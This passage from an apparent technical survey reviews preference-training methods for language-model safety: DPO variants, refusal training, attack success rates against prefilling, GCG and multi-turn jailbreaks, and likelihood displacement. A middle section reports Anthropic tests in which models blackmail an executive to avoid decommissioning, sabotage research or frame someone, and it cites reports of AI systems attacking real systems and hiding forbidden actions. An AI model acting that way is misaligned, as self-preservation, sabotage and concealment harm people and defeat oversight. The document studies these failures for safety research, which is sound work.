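Constitutional AI had a model revise its harmful replies, then left the originals out of the fine-tuning data. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, kept the originals as the worse answer in each pair. They wanted a chatbot to avoid a subject when told to. For example, an assistant for applicants to British universities must not discuss American ones. The title refers to the difficulty of not thinking about a pink elephant after someone mentions it. Language models have a similar problem, since telling them to avoid a subject can make them bring it up.

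The researchers built their data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of similar subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. One subject in each pair was forbidden and the other was the permitted alternative.
2. An open model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations in which the chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden subject.
3. The same model criticized the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it, removing the forbidden subject and steering back to the permitted one. It didn't see the plan at this stage, because the plan tended to keep the forbidden subject in the revision.
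4. A filter removed conversations in which the forbidden subject came up too early, was missing from the original reply, or survived the revision.
5. The original reply became the worse answer and the revision the better one, and DPO trained on the pair.

Since the revision is better by design, nobody has to rank the answers. The researchers call this method Direct Principle Feedback. They produced 162,000 conversations and trained two open models, OpenHermes-7B and OpenHermes-13B. The table shows how often models mentioned the forbidden subject in test conversations about new pairs of subjects.

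| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, telling OpenHermes-13B not to mention a subject had no effect. After training, the same instruction cut mentions by more than half, almost to GPT-4's level. Without the instruction, the trained model mentioned the subjects as often as before. It had therefore learned to follow the instruction rather than always avoid certain subjects, which is important when the same content is acceptable in one conversation but not in another. Its general ability barely changed.

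The experiment doesn't show that the contrast was responsible, because Castricato and colleagues didn't train a model on the revisions alone. They thought their conversations were unsuitable for SFT. GPT-4 also graded all the replies, including its own, but two of the researchers checked 200 of the grades, and one agreed with 98.5% of them and the other with 94.5%. The task is easier than most safety decisions in one respect, since the prompt specifies exactly what is forbidden.

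### Whether small edits make better pairs

If a model learns from the difference between two answers, the answers should differ only in what matters. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* by having a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, improve answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with as few changes as possible. In one case, the original answer counted two Paris restaurants in a table. The revision corrected the count to three and kept the same outline.

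Two other sets of pairs used the same 32,000 requests. In one, GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer from scratch, and in the other, it chose the better of two answers from Llama. The revised answers and the from-scratch answers come from the same strong model, but only the revisions stay close to the original answers.

They also changed the loss, because DPO doesn't specify whether the better answer should become more or less likely. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be β log(P/P₀) for the better and worse answers. Their loss, APO-zero, is

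−σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻)

Each term depends on only one answer, so the loss always favors making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. A second loss, APO-down, makes both less likely. It is for models that already write better answers than the "better" ones in the data, because making those answers more likely would make the model worse.

The table shows the percentage-point change in Llama's score on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

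| Source of the better answer | SFT on the better answer | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small revision by GPT-4-turbo | +0.65 / +2.70 | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo | +2.45 / +5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| Llama's own, chosen by GPT-4-turbo | +0.65 / +4.20 | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 |

Training the model to imitate the new answers improved it, but using DPO to contrast them with Llama's answers made it worse. The new answers must have been good, so the contrast probably caused the harm. Two models' answers to the same request differ in length, style and content, and DPO can reduce its loss by exaggerating any of these differences.

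Small revisions with APO-zero gave the best result, but the evidence that they make the best pairs is weaker than the June scores suggest. Their lead over pairs of Llama's own answers was 3 points in June and 0.6 points in August. Each score is also the best of 18 saved checkpoints, which favors methods whose results vary a lot during training. Pairs of Llama's own answers overlapped in wording almost as much as the revised pairs (39% compared with 43%), while the new answers overlapped much less with the originals (24%). Similar wording may therefore have helped both kinds of pair.

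According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), DPO is especially likely to lower the better answer's probability when the two answers differ little in wording. The report describes a variant, DPO-Positive, that penalizes this drop. How close the two answers should be in quality is a separate question, since a one-word edit can turn a safe instruction into a dangerous one.

### Choosing pairs for safety training

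Preference training can greatly raise a model's safety score. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) trained Falcon 11B on pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its safety score, the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged harmless, rose from 57.64% to 99.90%. The model lost some general ability, especially in mathematics, and the score doesn't measure whether the answers were useful.

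Ordinary preference data can train a model to comply with harmful requests. A person who judges only helpfulness might prefer the theft instructions to the overview because the instructions answer the question more fully. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses data with a separate safety label for each answer. It subtracts a fixed amount C from the reward of every unsafe answer and repeats the DPO derivation. If the preferred answer is safe and the other is unsafe, the model has to separate them by an extra margin of C.

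If only the preferred answer is unsafe, a large enough C reverses the preference. Large values of C make training unstable, so the researchers edit the data before training. They swap the two answers when only the preferred one is unsafe, and discard the pair when both are unsafe, since the ideal model would give neither. They report a better balance of safety and helpfulness on two small models. Data in which workers chose between two harmful replies made Anthropic's early assistants evasive, and the second rule would remove much of that data.

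The better answer may also be unlike anything the model would write. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that many safety pairs reinforce unnatural refusals for this reason, and proposes choosing both answers from the model's own samples. The method skips a request when none of the samples is safe, so it can't use requests on which the model always fails. Reinforcement learning from a model's own answers has the same limitation.

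Training on pairs of whole answers can also miss mistakes in a model's reasoning, since a reasoning model may work through harmful details before it writes a safe final answer. If the better response is chosen by its final answer, training can reward the harmful reasoning too. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) proposes comparing the reasoning and the final answer separately, across several candidates at once.

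### Whether pairs teach a model when to refuse

Developers usually apply DPO after SFT, and some experiments suggest that the two stages teach different things. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to make existing models less toxic without changing their parameters. They instead trained a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that goes in front of every request. The good answers came from safer versions of the same models and the bad ones from the originals. The researchers kept a pair only if the toxicity gap was large and the better answer was itself acceptable.

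SFT alone gave fluent text but left toxicity close to its original level. After SFT, the model ranked safe answers above unsafe ones about half the time, no better than chance, and this figure rose only during DPO. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent. SFT followed by DPO did well on both measures. With Llama-2-7B, the share of test prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts fell from 99.2% to 12.5% after both stages. However, a 50-token prefix can learn much less than a whole network, so SFT may have looked weaker here than it would in ordinary fine-tuning.

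Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, reached a similar conclusion in Hausa, a major West African language. They translated 10,000 safety pairs from English, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, and tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Google's Gemini graded the replies. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

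| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 1.000 | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT + DPO, 3,000 examples | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT + DPO, 10,000 examples | 1.000 | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

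Adding DPO cut the false refusal rate to 0.110 while the model still refused every harmful request, but the quality of the Hausa in its refusals collapsed. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. They attribute the collapse to the DPO loss, which rewards a gap in probability between the good and bad answers rather than good Hausa.

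The scores suggest a simpler explanation, that DPO undid most of what SFT had taught. After DPO, the model scored almost the same as the untrained model on nearly every measure. Their sample replies were also similar. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, both the untrained model and the DPO models wrote confused sentences about the shop and never refused. Gemini was instructed to count any harmless reply as safe, so a model that couldn't write Hausa got a perfect refusal score.

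The low rate of false refusals, 0.110, is also doubtful. The helpfulness score gives one point for a helpful answer and half a point for a partly helpful one, so a score of 0.255 means that at least 49% of the replies to harmless requests were refusals or useless. The 0.110 figure must therefore rest on a narrower definition of refusal.

The study gives good evidence that SFT taught the model how to refuse, since only the SFT models wrote many readable refusals. The claim that DPO teaches when to refuse has less support. The rankings that Arif and colleagues measured are better evidence for it, but they concern toxic text rather than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. In the English experiment by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, a strong DPO setting led to far more over-refusal than SFT.

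### Separating the refusal from the penalty

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to teaching refusals. They object that DPO stops adjusting the model once the gap between the good and bad answers is wide enough, even if the refusal is still unlikely, and that it does nothing to make answers outside the pair less likely.

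An invented example with single-token answers shows both problems. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.9, a refusal 0.001 and all other answers 0.099. DPO raises the refusal's score, lowers the harmful answer's score by the same amount and leaves the other scores alone. When each of the two scores has moved by 3, the probabilities are:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
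| Harmful answer | 0.900 | 0.273 |
| Refusal | 0.001 | 0.123 |
| All other answers | 0.099 | 0.604 |

With β = 0.5, the weight w has fallen from 0.50 to 0.05, although the model is still more than twice as likely to give the harmful answer as the refusal. At this point, SFT would push the refusal's score up with a strength of 0.88 and push every other score down. Similarly, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found in real training that small revisions became more likely relative to the original answers, but the models still gave the original answers a higher probability.

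The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, called DOOR, gives each aim its own loss term. One term is ordinary SFT on the refusal, with the first k tokens of a harmful answer inserted before it:

−log P(y⁺ | x, y⁻₁, …, y⁻ₖ)

The number k varies at random, so the model learns to stop and refuse at different points in a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues used much the same method to train models to recover from mistaken openings in mathematics. The other term is the NPO penalty on the harmful answer, which shrinks as the model becomes less likely to give that answer. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that mark the switch to a refusal, such as "cannot". All the methods compared also included training on ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities.

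The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, except in the last column, which shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model refused. GCG is an attack that adds a computer-optimized string of characters to the request.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
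| SFT with harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Most of the protection against prefilling attacks came from training the model to refuse after a harmful opening. DOOR's penalty lowered the success rate of these attacks only from 7.1% to 5.5%, but it cut the success rates of GCG and AutoDAN attacks by about a third. The penalty therefore added protection that corrections alone didn't provide, with almost no increase in over-refusal. Part of DOOR's advantage over DPO may come from its data, since adding harmful openings to DPO's training also made the model more resistant.

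None of these methods did much to stop attacks spread over several turns of conversation. With representation rerouting, another defense that changes the model's internal activations on harmful content, 21.3% of those attacks succeeded. But 33.8% of prefilling attacks also succeeded against it, far more than against DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their methods did poorly on long conversations because the refusal training didn't include any.

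## Teaching the reasons for a boundary

Adding long conversations to Zhao and colleagues' refusal training would probably help against attacks spread over several turns, but developers can't list every situation in which a model might do harm. Some researchers therefore want models to learn why an action is wrong. They argue that models learn only particular cases from examples, whether corrected or penalized.

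The same examples can fit several principles. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. One policy is to hire the cheapest crew. Another is to follow a charter that rules out unqualified crews and then favors those that have had the least work. The researchers can set the prices so that both policies pick the same crew. Even thousands of correct answers in such cases wouldn't determine what the model should do when the charter's crew isn't the cheapest. Penalizing mistakes wouldn't settle the question either, because every wrong crew in these cases is wrong under both policies.

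Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. A model that declines to give theft instructions may have learned to avoid helping with crimes, or only to avoid requests that mention stealing. An explanation gives the reason for refusing, and that reason may also apply to requests that look quite different.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The most detailed evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions while working on their own with tools such as email. In one test, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads company messages revealing that Kyle, who is in charge of decommissioning it, is having an affair. The model could threaten to expose him unless he cancels the decommissioning. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage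 research or frame someone for a crime.

No user asks for anything harmful in these tests. The model has to identify the boundary itself, while its assigned goal favors crossing it. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools.

### Training on scenarios close to the test

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests. They sampled answers to these scenarios and used a model as a judge to keep only those in which the assistant behaved well. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts only cut its average rate of misbehavior on the three tests from 22% to 15%.

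The filter discarded bad answers without replacing them, so the answers it kept were not corrected mistakes. Most were probably close to what the model would have written anyway. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness when they left the refusal instruction out of ThinkSafe.

A second version was closer to correction. Before sampling answers, the researchers added an instruction, such as one to oppose deception and work openly within established rules. They filtered the answers as before and removed the instruction for training, much as ThinkSafe does. The best instruction reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

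In both versions, the assistant took the right action, but the instruction made it explain more of its reasoning. In a sample written without the instruction, an assistant that assesses damaged ships considers sabotaging a rival system and rejects the idea in two sentences. In a sample written with it, an assistant explains that altering performance data would falsify records, calls the company's way of comparing systems inadequate, and decides to object through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the instruction could have improved the answers in other ways.

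### Advice to people in ethical dilemmas

In the next dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act on more of the network without human approval. The current limit was set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new limit, explains why the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests faster approvals and separate rules for actions that are easy to reverse.

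To create this data, Claude invented a scenario based on a section of Anthropic's constitution, then wrote and improved a user's request. It answered the request under an instruction to follow the constitution, then reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehavior on the three tests |
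|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered answers (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers written under an instruction (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice, with the final rewriting (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

About 3 million tokens of advice thus did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. But only the advice answers went through the final rewriting, so the type of scenario alone can't explain the result. Without the rewriting, the advice barely helped and did much worse than test-like answers written under an instruction, so the rewriting accounts for most of the gain. Kutasov and colleagues report no run with rewritten answers to the test-like scenarios. Such a run might have needed just as little data.

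The result is good evidence for careful correction, although the model that wrote the drafts had already been told to follow the constitution, so many of them were probably mediocre rather than harmful. It provides little evidence about penalties. The researchers mention that reinforcement learning on the same requests had similar effects, but they give no figures.

Training on advice had a clearer advantage in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behavior, while training on test-like scenarios brought no improvement there. Anthropic saw something similar in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many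 other ways, but the pattern fits the audit. It also suggests a drawback of training on a test, which is that developers can no longer rely on the score to detect problems elsewhere.

### Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the model reasons without showing it any conversations. They suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about AI that end badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

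The researchers had models write documents in the style of web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution. They added fictional stories that show an AI behaving well and describe how it reaches its decisions. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The researchers trained a model to predict the next token of this text, then trained it on a small set of general chats.

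The best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates aren't comparable with the figures in the table, because they cover only the blackmail test and the models had much less safety training to begin with. More text kept helping, up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount tried. Adding about 12,000 stories of emotionally balanced AIs to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure.

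These gains also held on a shorter version of the automated audit. The models trained on the documents were ahead before reinforcement learning on harmlessness and remained ahead after it.

It is less certain that the explanations in the text caused the documents' benefit. The researchers say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work as well. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats. The tools were useless for the task and the change taught no reasons, yet the model improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Some of the documents' benefit may also come from variety.

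### When examples override the principle

Anthropic published a companion study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in the same month. Midtraining takes place between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the study uses it to teach the model the content of its spec, the document that describes its intended behavior. Anthropic reports that this shapes and improves how the model generalizes from later training on examples. The model learns a principle from the midtraining documents, and the examples then lead it to act on that principle.

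Baines and colleagues tested this idea in their shipping world. They trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents. One version's documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and the other's described dispatchers who maximize profit. Both versions then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two policies agree, so the examples did not favor either one. When the policies later disagreed, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

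The effect was fragile, though. When the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

The charter documents also had a limited effect on rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, and models learned those five fully even without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but a smaller model's only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller still when the documents described these two clauses in general terms instead of showing them in use. Some of the apparent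 learning from descriptions may therefore come from examples inside the documents.

A defender of teaching reasons could object that the charter contains few reasons that a model could learn. It is mostly a procedure, with tie-breakers, such as the number of days since a crew last worked, that nobody could derive from one another. For at least some documents, the researchers asked the writer to make clear that the clerk applies a rule because its objective is to apply the charter exactly. That is a motive for obedience, whereas Anthropic tries to explain in its constitution why its principles are good. The objection is fair for the two missing clauses but weaker for the 2% result, where the model knew the charter and had been following it. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, but the sensitivity to conflicting examples appeared across several model sizes and amounts of midtraining.

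An earlier experiment that included reasons found little benefit. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which an AI chose the better action and the text explained why it had avoided the alternative. They trained another copy on documents about AIs that chose the worse action. After training in mathematics and coding, the two copies scored about the same on most tests of chat behavior. On tests of agents, neither differed significantly from a model trained without the documents. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the other copy.

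The blackmail test was an exception, since the copy with the good examples behaved better, in line with Anthropic's result. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic found that the documents and safety training reinforced each other. Documents may therefore help mainly when later training supports the same principles.

Another Anthropic team was more pessimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 until at least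 May 2026, so the judgment probably covers models that had learned reasons as well as cases. The update gives the team's general assessment and does not compare the two kinds of training, but it makes a near-zero score on the blackmail test less reassuring.

Training on cases can also generalize better than Anthropic's first attempt suggests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery, using public tests to measure progress. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents hadn't used and in multi-turn audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

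### Whether explaining is a form of correction

In the advice dataset, the explanation is part of the answer, and the model trains on it with ordinary SFT. Suppose an answer to request x gives a reason r and then a decision a. By the rule for multiplying probabilities, its loss is

−log P(r | x) − log P(a | x, r)

The first term teaches the model to state the reason, and the second teaches it to make a decision that follows from that reason. Without the reason, the loss is −log P(a | x), which the model can reduce by linking the decision to any feature of the request. For the car-thief question, the reason might be that common methods are public knowledge and useful to owners, while a guide to stealing a particular car mainly helps a thief. A model that learned this could apply it to a question about burglars. Teaching reasons in this form is a kind of correction that uses the same loss with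 a more informative target.

A model can learn the first term, giving the reason, without learning the second, acting on it. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of SFT on the ambiguous cases, one model often reasoned with the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still hired the cheaper crew. The order also matters, because if the decision comes before the reason, the terms become −log P(a | x) − log P(r | x, a), and the model learns to justify a decision that it didn't base on the reason.

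A direct test would train a model on the same requests and decisions, once with the explanations and once without. Lee and colleagues came close when they cut the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, which made one model much less safe and another slightly safer. Constitutional AI's critiques can't provide this test, because the final training data didn't include the reasons in them.

Training on documents and stories is a separate method because it neither replaces a bad answer to a request nor penalizes one. It comes before training on corrected or penalized mistakes and changes the model's predictions about how an AI will behave, so developers can combine it with either method.

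## Where the probability taken from a mistake goes

Explanations and corrected answers both show a model what to do instead of making a mistake. A penalty alone makes the mistake less likely, so other answers become more likely, and the model's existing probabilities largely determine which ones.

### One training step on the car-thief question

The invented model from the car-thief example shows how much the methods differ. We can treat each of its four answers as a single token, so each has one score, or *logit*. A training step of size 1 changes each logit by the push it gets from the loss.

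An unlikelihood penalty lowers the logit of the theft instructions by 0.50 and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.30 for the blunt refusal, 0.15 for the overview and 0.05 for the nonsense. SFT on the overview raises its logit by 0.85 and lowers those of the theft instructions by 0.50, the refusal by 0.30 and the nonsense by 0.05. The first step of DPO with β = 1 raises the overview's logit by 0.5, lowers that of the theft instructions by 0.5, and does not change the other two.

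Each new probability is the old one multiplied by e raised to the change in its logit, then divided by the total of these products. For the blunt refusal under the penalty, 0.30 × e^0.30 is 0.405, and dividing by the total of 0.935 gives 0.433.

| Answer | Before | Penalty on the instructions | SFT on the overview | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft instructions | 0.500 | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.337 |
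| Blunt refusal | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.241 | 0.333 |
| Safe overview | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.380 | 0.275 |
| Nonsense | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.051 | 0.056 |

All three methods make the theft instructions less likely by about the same amount, so a test that counted only harmful answers would barely distinguish the methods. But under the penalty, about 76% of the probability that the instructions lose goes to the blunt refusal and only 21% to the overview. The refusal started with 60% of the probability outside the mistake, so it gains more than its proportional share. Because the refusal was already more likely, its logit rises more, and softmax then applies that rise to a larger starting probability.

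Repeating the step widens the difference. After five penalty steps, the blunt refusal has a probability of 0.64 and the overview 0.19, and the overview's probability has been falling since the third step. Five steps of SFT raise the overview to 0.84, and five steps on the pair raise it to 0.49. Real training uses much smaller steps, with different settings for each method, so these figures illustrate where the probability goes, not how fast each method works.

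### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this tendency the *squeezing effect*. They analyze a simplified model in which only the last layer is trained, and prove that one penalty step always makes the penalized answer less likely and the most likely alternative more likely. Other answers can lose probability without being penalized, especially when the model already strongly favors one answer.

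Softmax divides the exponential of each answer's logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so training can make an answer less likely either by lowering its logit or by raising other logits, which increases the sum. Raising the largest of those other logits increases the sum fastest.

The effect gets worse when the penalized answer is already improbable. Suppose a developer uses gradient ascent to penalize the nonsense answer, which has a probability of only 0.05. This loss lowers the nonsense answer's logit by 0.95 and raises the logit of each other answer by that answer's probability.

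| Answer | Before | After penalizing the nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Theft instructions | 0.500 | 0.579 |
| Blunt refusal | 0.300 | 0.285 |
| Safe overview | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Nonsense | 0.050 | 0.014 |

The probability of the nonsense answer falls by 0.036, but the probability of the theft instructions rises by 0.079. The other 0.043 comes from the two safe answers. Penalizing a fairly harmless mistake has made the model more dangerous, because its most likely answer was harmful.

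The size of this effect depends heavily on the loss. An unlikelihood penalty on the same nonsense would lower its logit by only 0.05, and the probability of the theft instructions would rise to just 0.505. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives a similar limit for GRPO, where the push on each alternative is proportional to the product of its probability and the penalized token's. The most likely alternative still gains most, but the effect is small when the penalized token is improbable.

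DPO has a weaker safeguard in its weight w, which should shrink for bad answers that the model has already learned to avoid. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, argues that the weight often doesn't shrink enough. It attributes the squeezing effect to these "easy negatives" rather than to preference training itself.

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, looks for the effect in real training. Ren trained a model with ten passes of SFT, then with DPO on fixed pairs of answers. During DPO, both answers in each pair became less likely, and so did unrelated text that the model had never trained on. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the better answer. The sequence of these tokens became steadily more likely, although it wasn't always grammatical.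 Some of the trained models also kept repeating themselves, including one that thanked the user over and over.

This result needs more explanation, because the squeezing effect should cancel out when a penalty comes with an equal push toward a good answer. In the preference-pair column of the first table, for example, the logits of the blunt refusal and the nonsense don't change. Ren argues that squeezing builds up in longer answers, where the cancellation is only partial after the first token where the good and bad answers differ.

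A small experiment supports this. Ren trained a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens on random sequences. Training on good examples alone spread the model's probability more evenly over the tokens, while promoting and penalizing examples in equal amounts concentrated it on a few.

### Why a preferred answer can become less likely

The squeezing effect offers one explanation for likelihood displacement, the fall in the better answer's probability during training on preference pairs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that it can't be the only one. They prove that displacement is impossible in a model like the one in the tables, where each answer is one token and training changes only the last layer. The better answer's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

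1 − P(y⁺ | x) + P(y⁻ | x)

which is never negative. For the overview and the theft instructions, it is 1 − 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.35.

Real training also changes the layers below. These layers turn the request into a list of numbers h, the model's internal representation of the text so far. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers W(z), and its logit is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Because all tokens share h, changing it moves every logit at once. Training on a pair of single-token answers moves h in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), which changes the logit of any token z in proportion to

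W(z) · (W(y⁺) − W(y⁻))

Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and each token has just two made-up values, one for how negative it is and one for how plain it is.

| Token | Numbers | Change in logit through h |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Never (penalized) | (3, −1) | −5 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), which points toward less negative, plainer words. "Yes" fits that direction better than "No" does, so it gains the most probability. The last layer also directly raises "No", so "No" becomes less likely only if the indirect effect is larger.

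Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used DPO to train each model on a single example, which asked whether the model would say a given statement and paired a preferred one-token answer with a dispreferred one. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01. By the fifth training step, the average probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40.

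The reversal didn't last, and by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front of it. The model treats this as a different token, but it means what the developer wanted. Other pairs gave milder results. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers. A fall in the better answer's probability can therefore indicate harm, but doesn't prove it.

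These experiments used a single request and one-token answers, so effects could not build up over a long answer or across many examples, as they do in Ren's explanation. Changes to the shared representation can therefore cause displacement by themselves. Ren's evidence suggests that squeezing adds to the displacement in longer training, since even unrelated text became less likely.

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers can also make both more likely, even when one is unsafe, according to *Common Pitfalls of Margin-based Preference Optimization in Language Model Alignment*. When the parameter changes that promote one answer also strongly promote the other, their probabilities tend to rise or fall together.

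### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO solely to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of several hundred unsafe requests. A judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always counted as better than compliance. When both answers refused or both complied, a general-purpose reward model picked the better one.

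| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training requests, and the rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The damage took only about a dozen updates, from one pass through about 370 requests in batches of 32.

Over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, so most of the penalized responses were refusals. The loss trained the models to distinguish one refusal from another, much like "No" from "Never". Probability moved away from the preferred refusal, and some of it went to compliance. Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals didn't cause the shift.

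When the researchers trained the models only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two compliant answers, refusal rates fell in both cases. They didn't fall when each pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer, and the better answers in those pairs became more likely. People had labeled these mixed pairs, and the answers came from a variety of other models. Training on the mixed pairs also used a learning rate one-fifth as large, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it fits the theory.

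The result is therefore a strong argument against pairing two refusals and a weaker one against penalties in general. A developer can easily build such pairs by mistake, since a model with some safety training will often refuse both times when asked for two answers. The makeup of the pairs also helps explain why Zhang, Yang and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained models with DPO on pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer.

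### Removing pairs and supporting the good answer

The most direct remedy is to drop pairs whose answers are too similar. Similarity here refers to the model's internal representations, which can differ a lot from similarity in wording. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal representations at each position of the better answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the worse one. Razin and colleagues score each pair with

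H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

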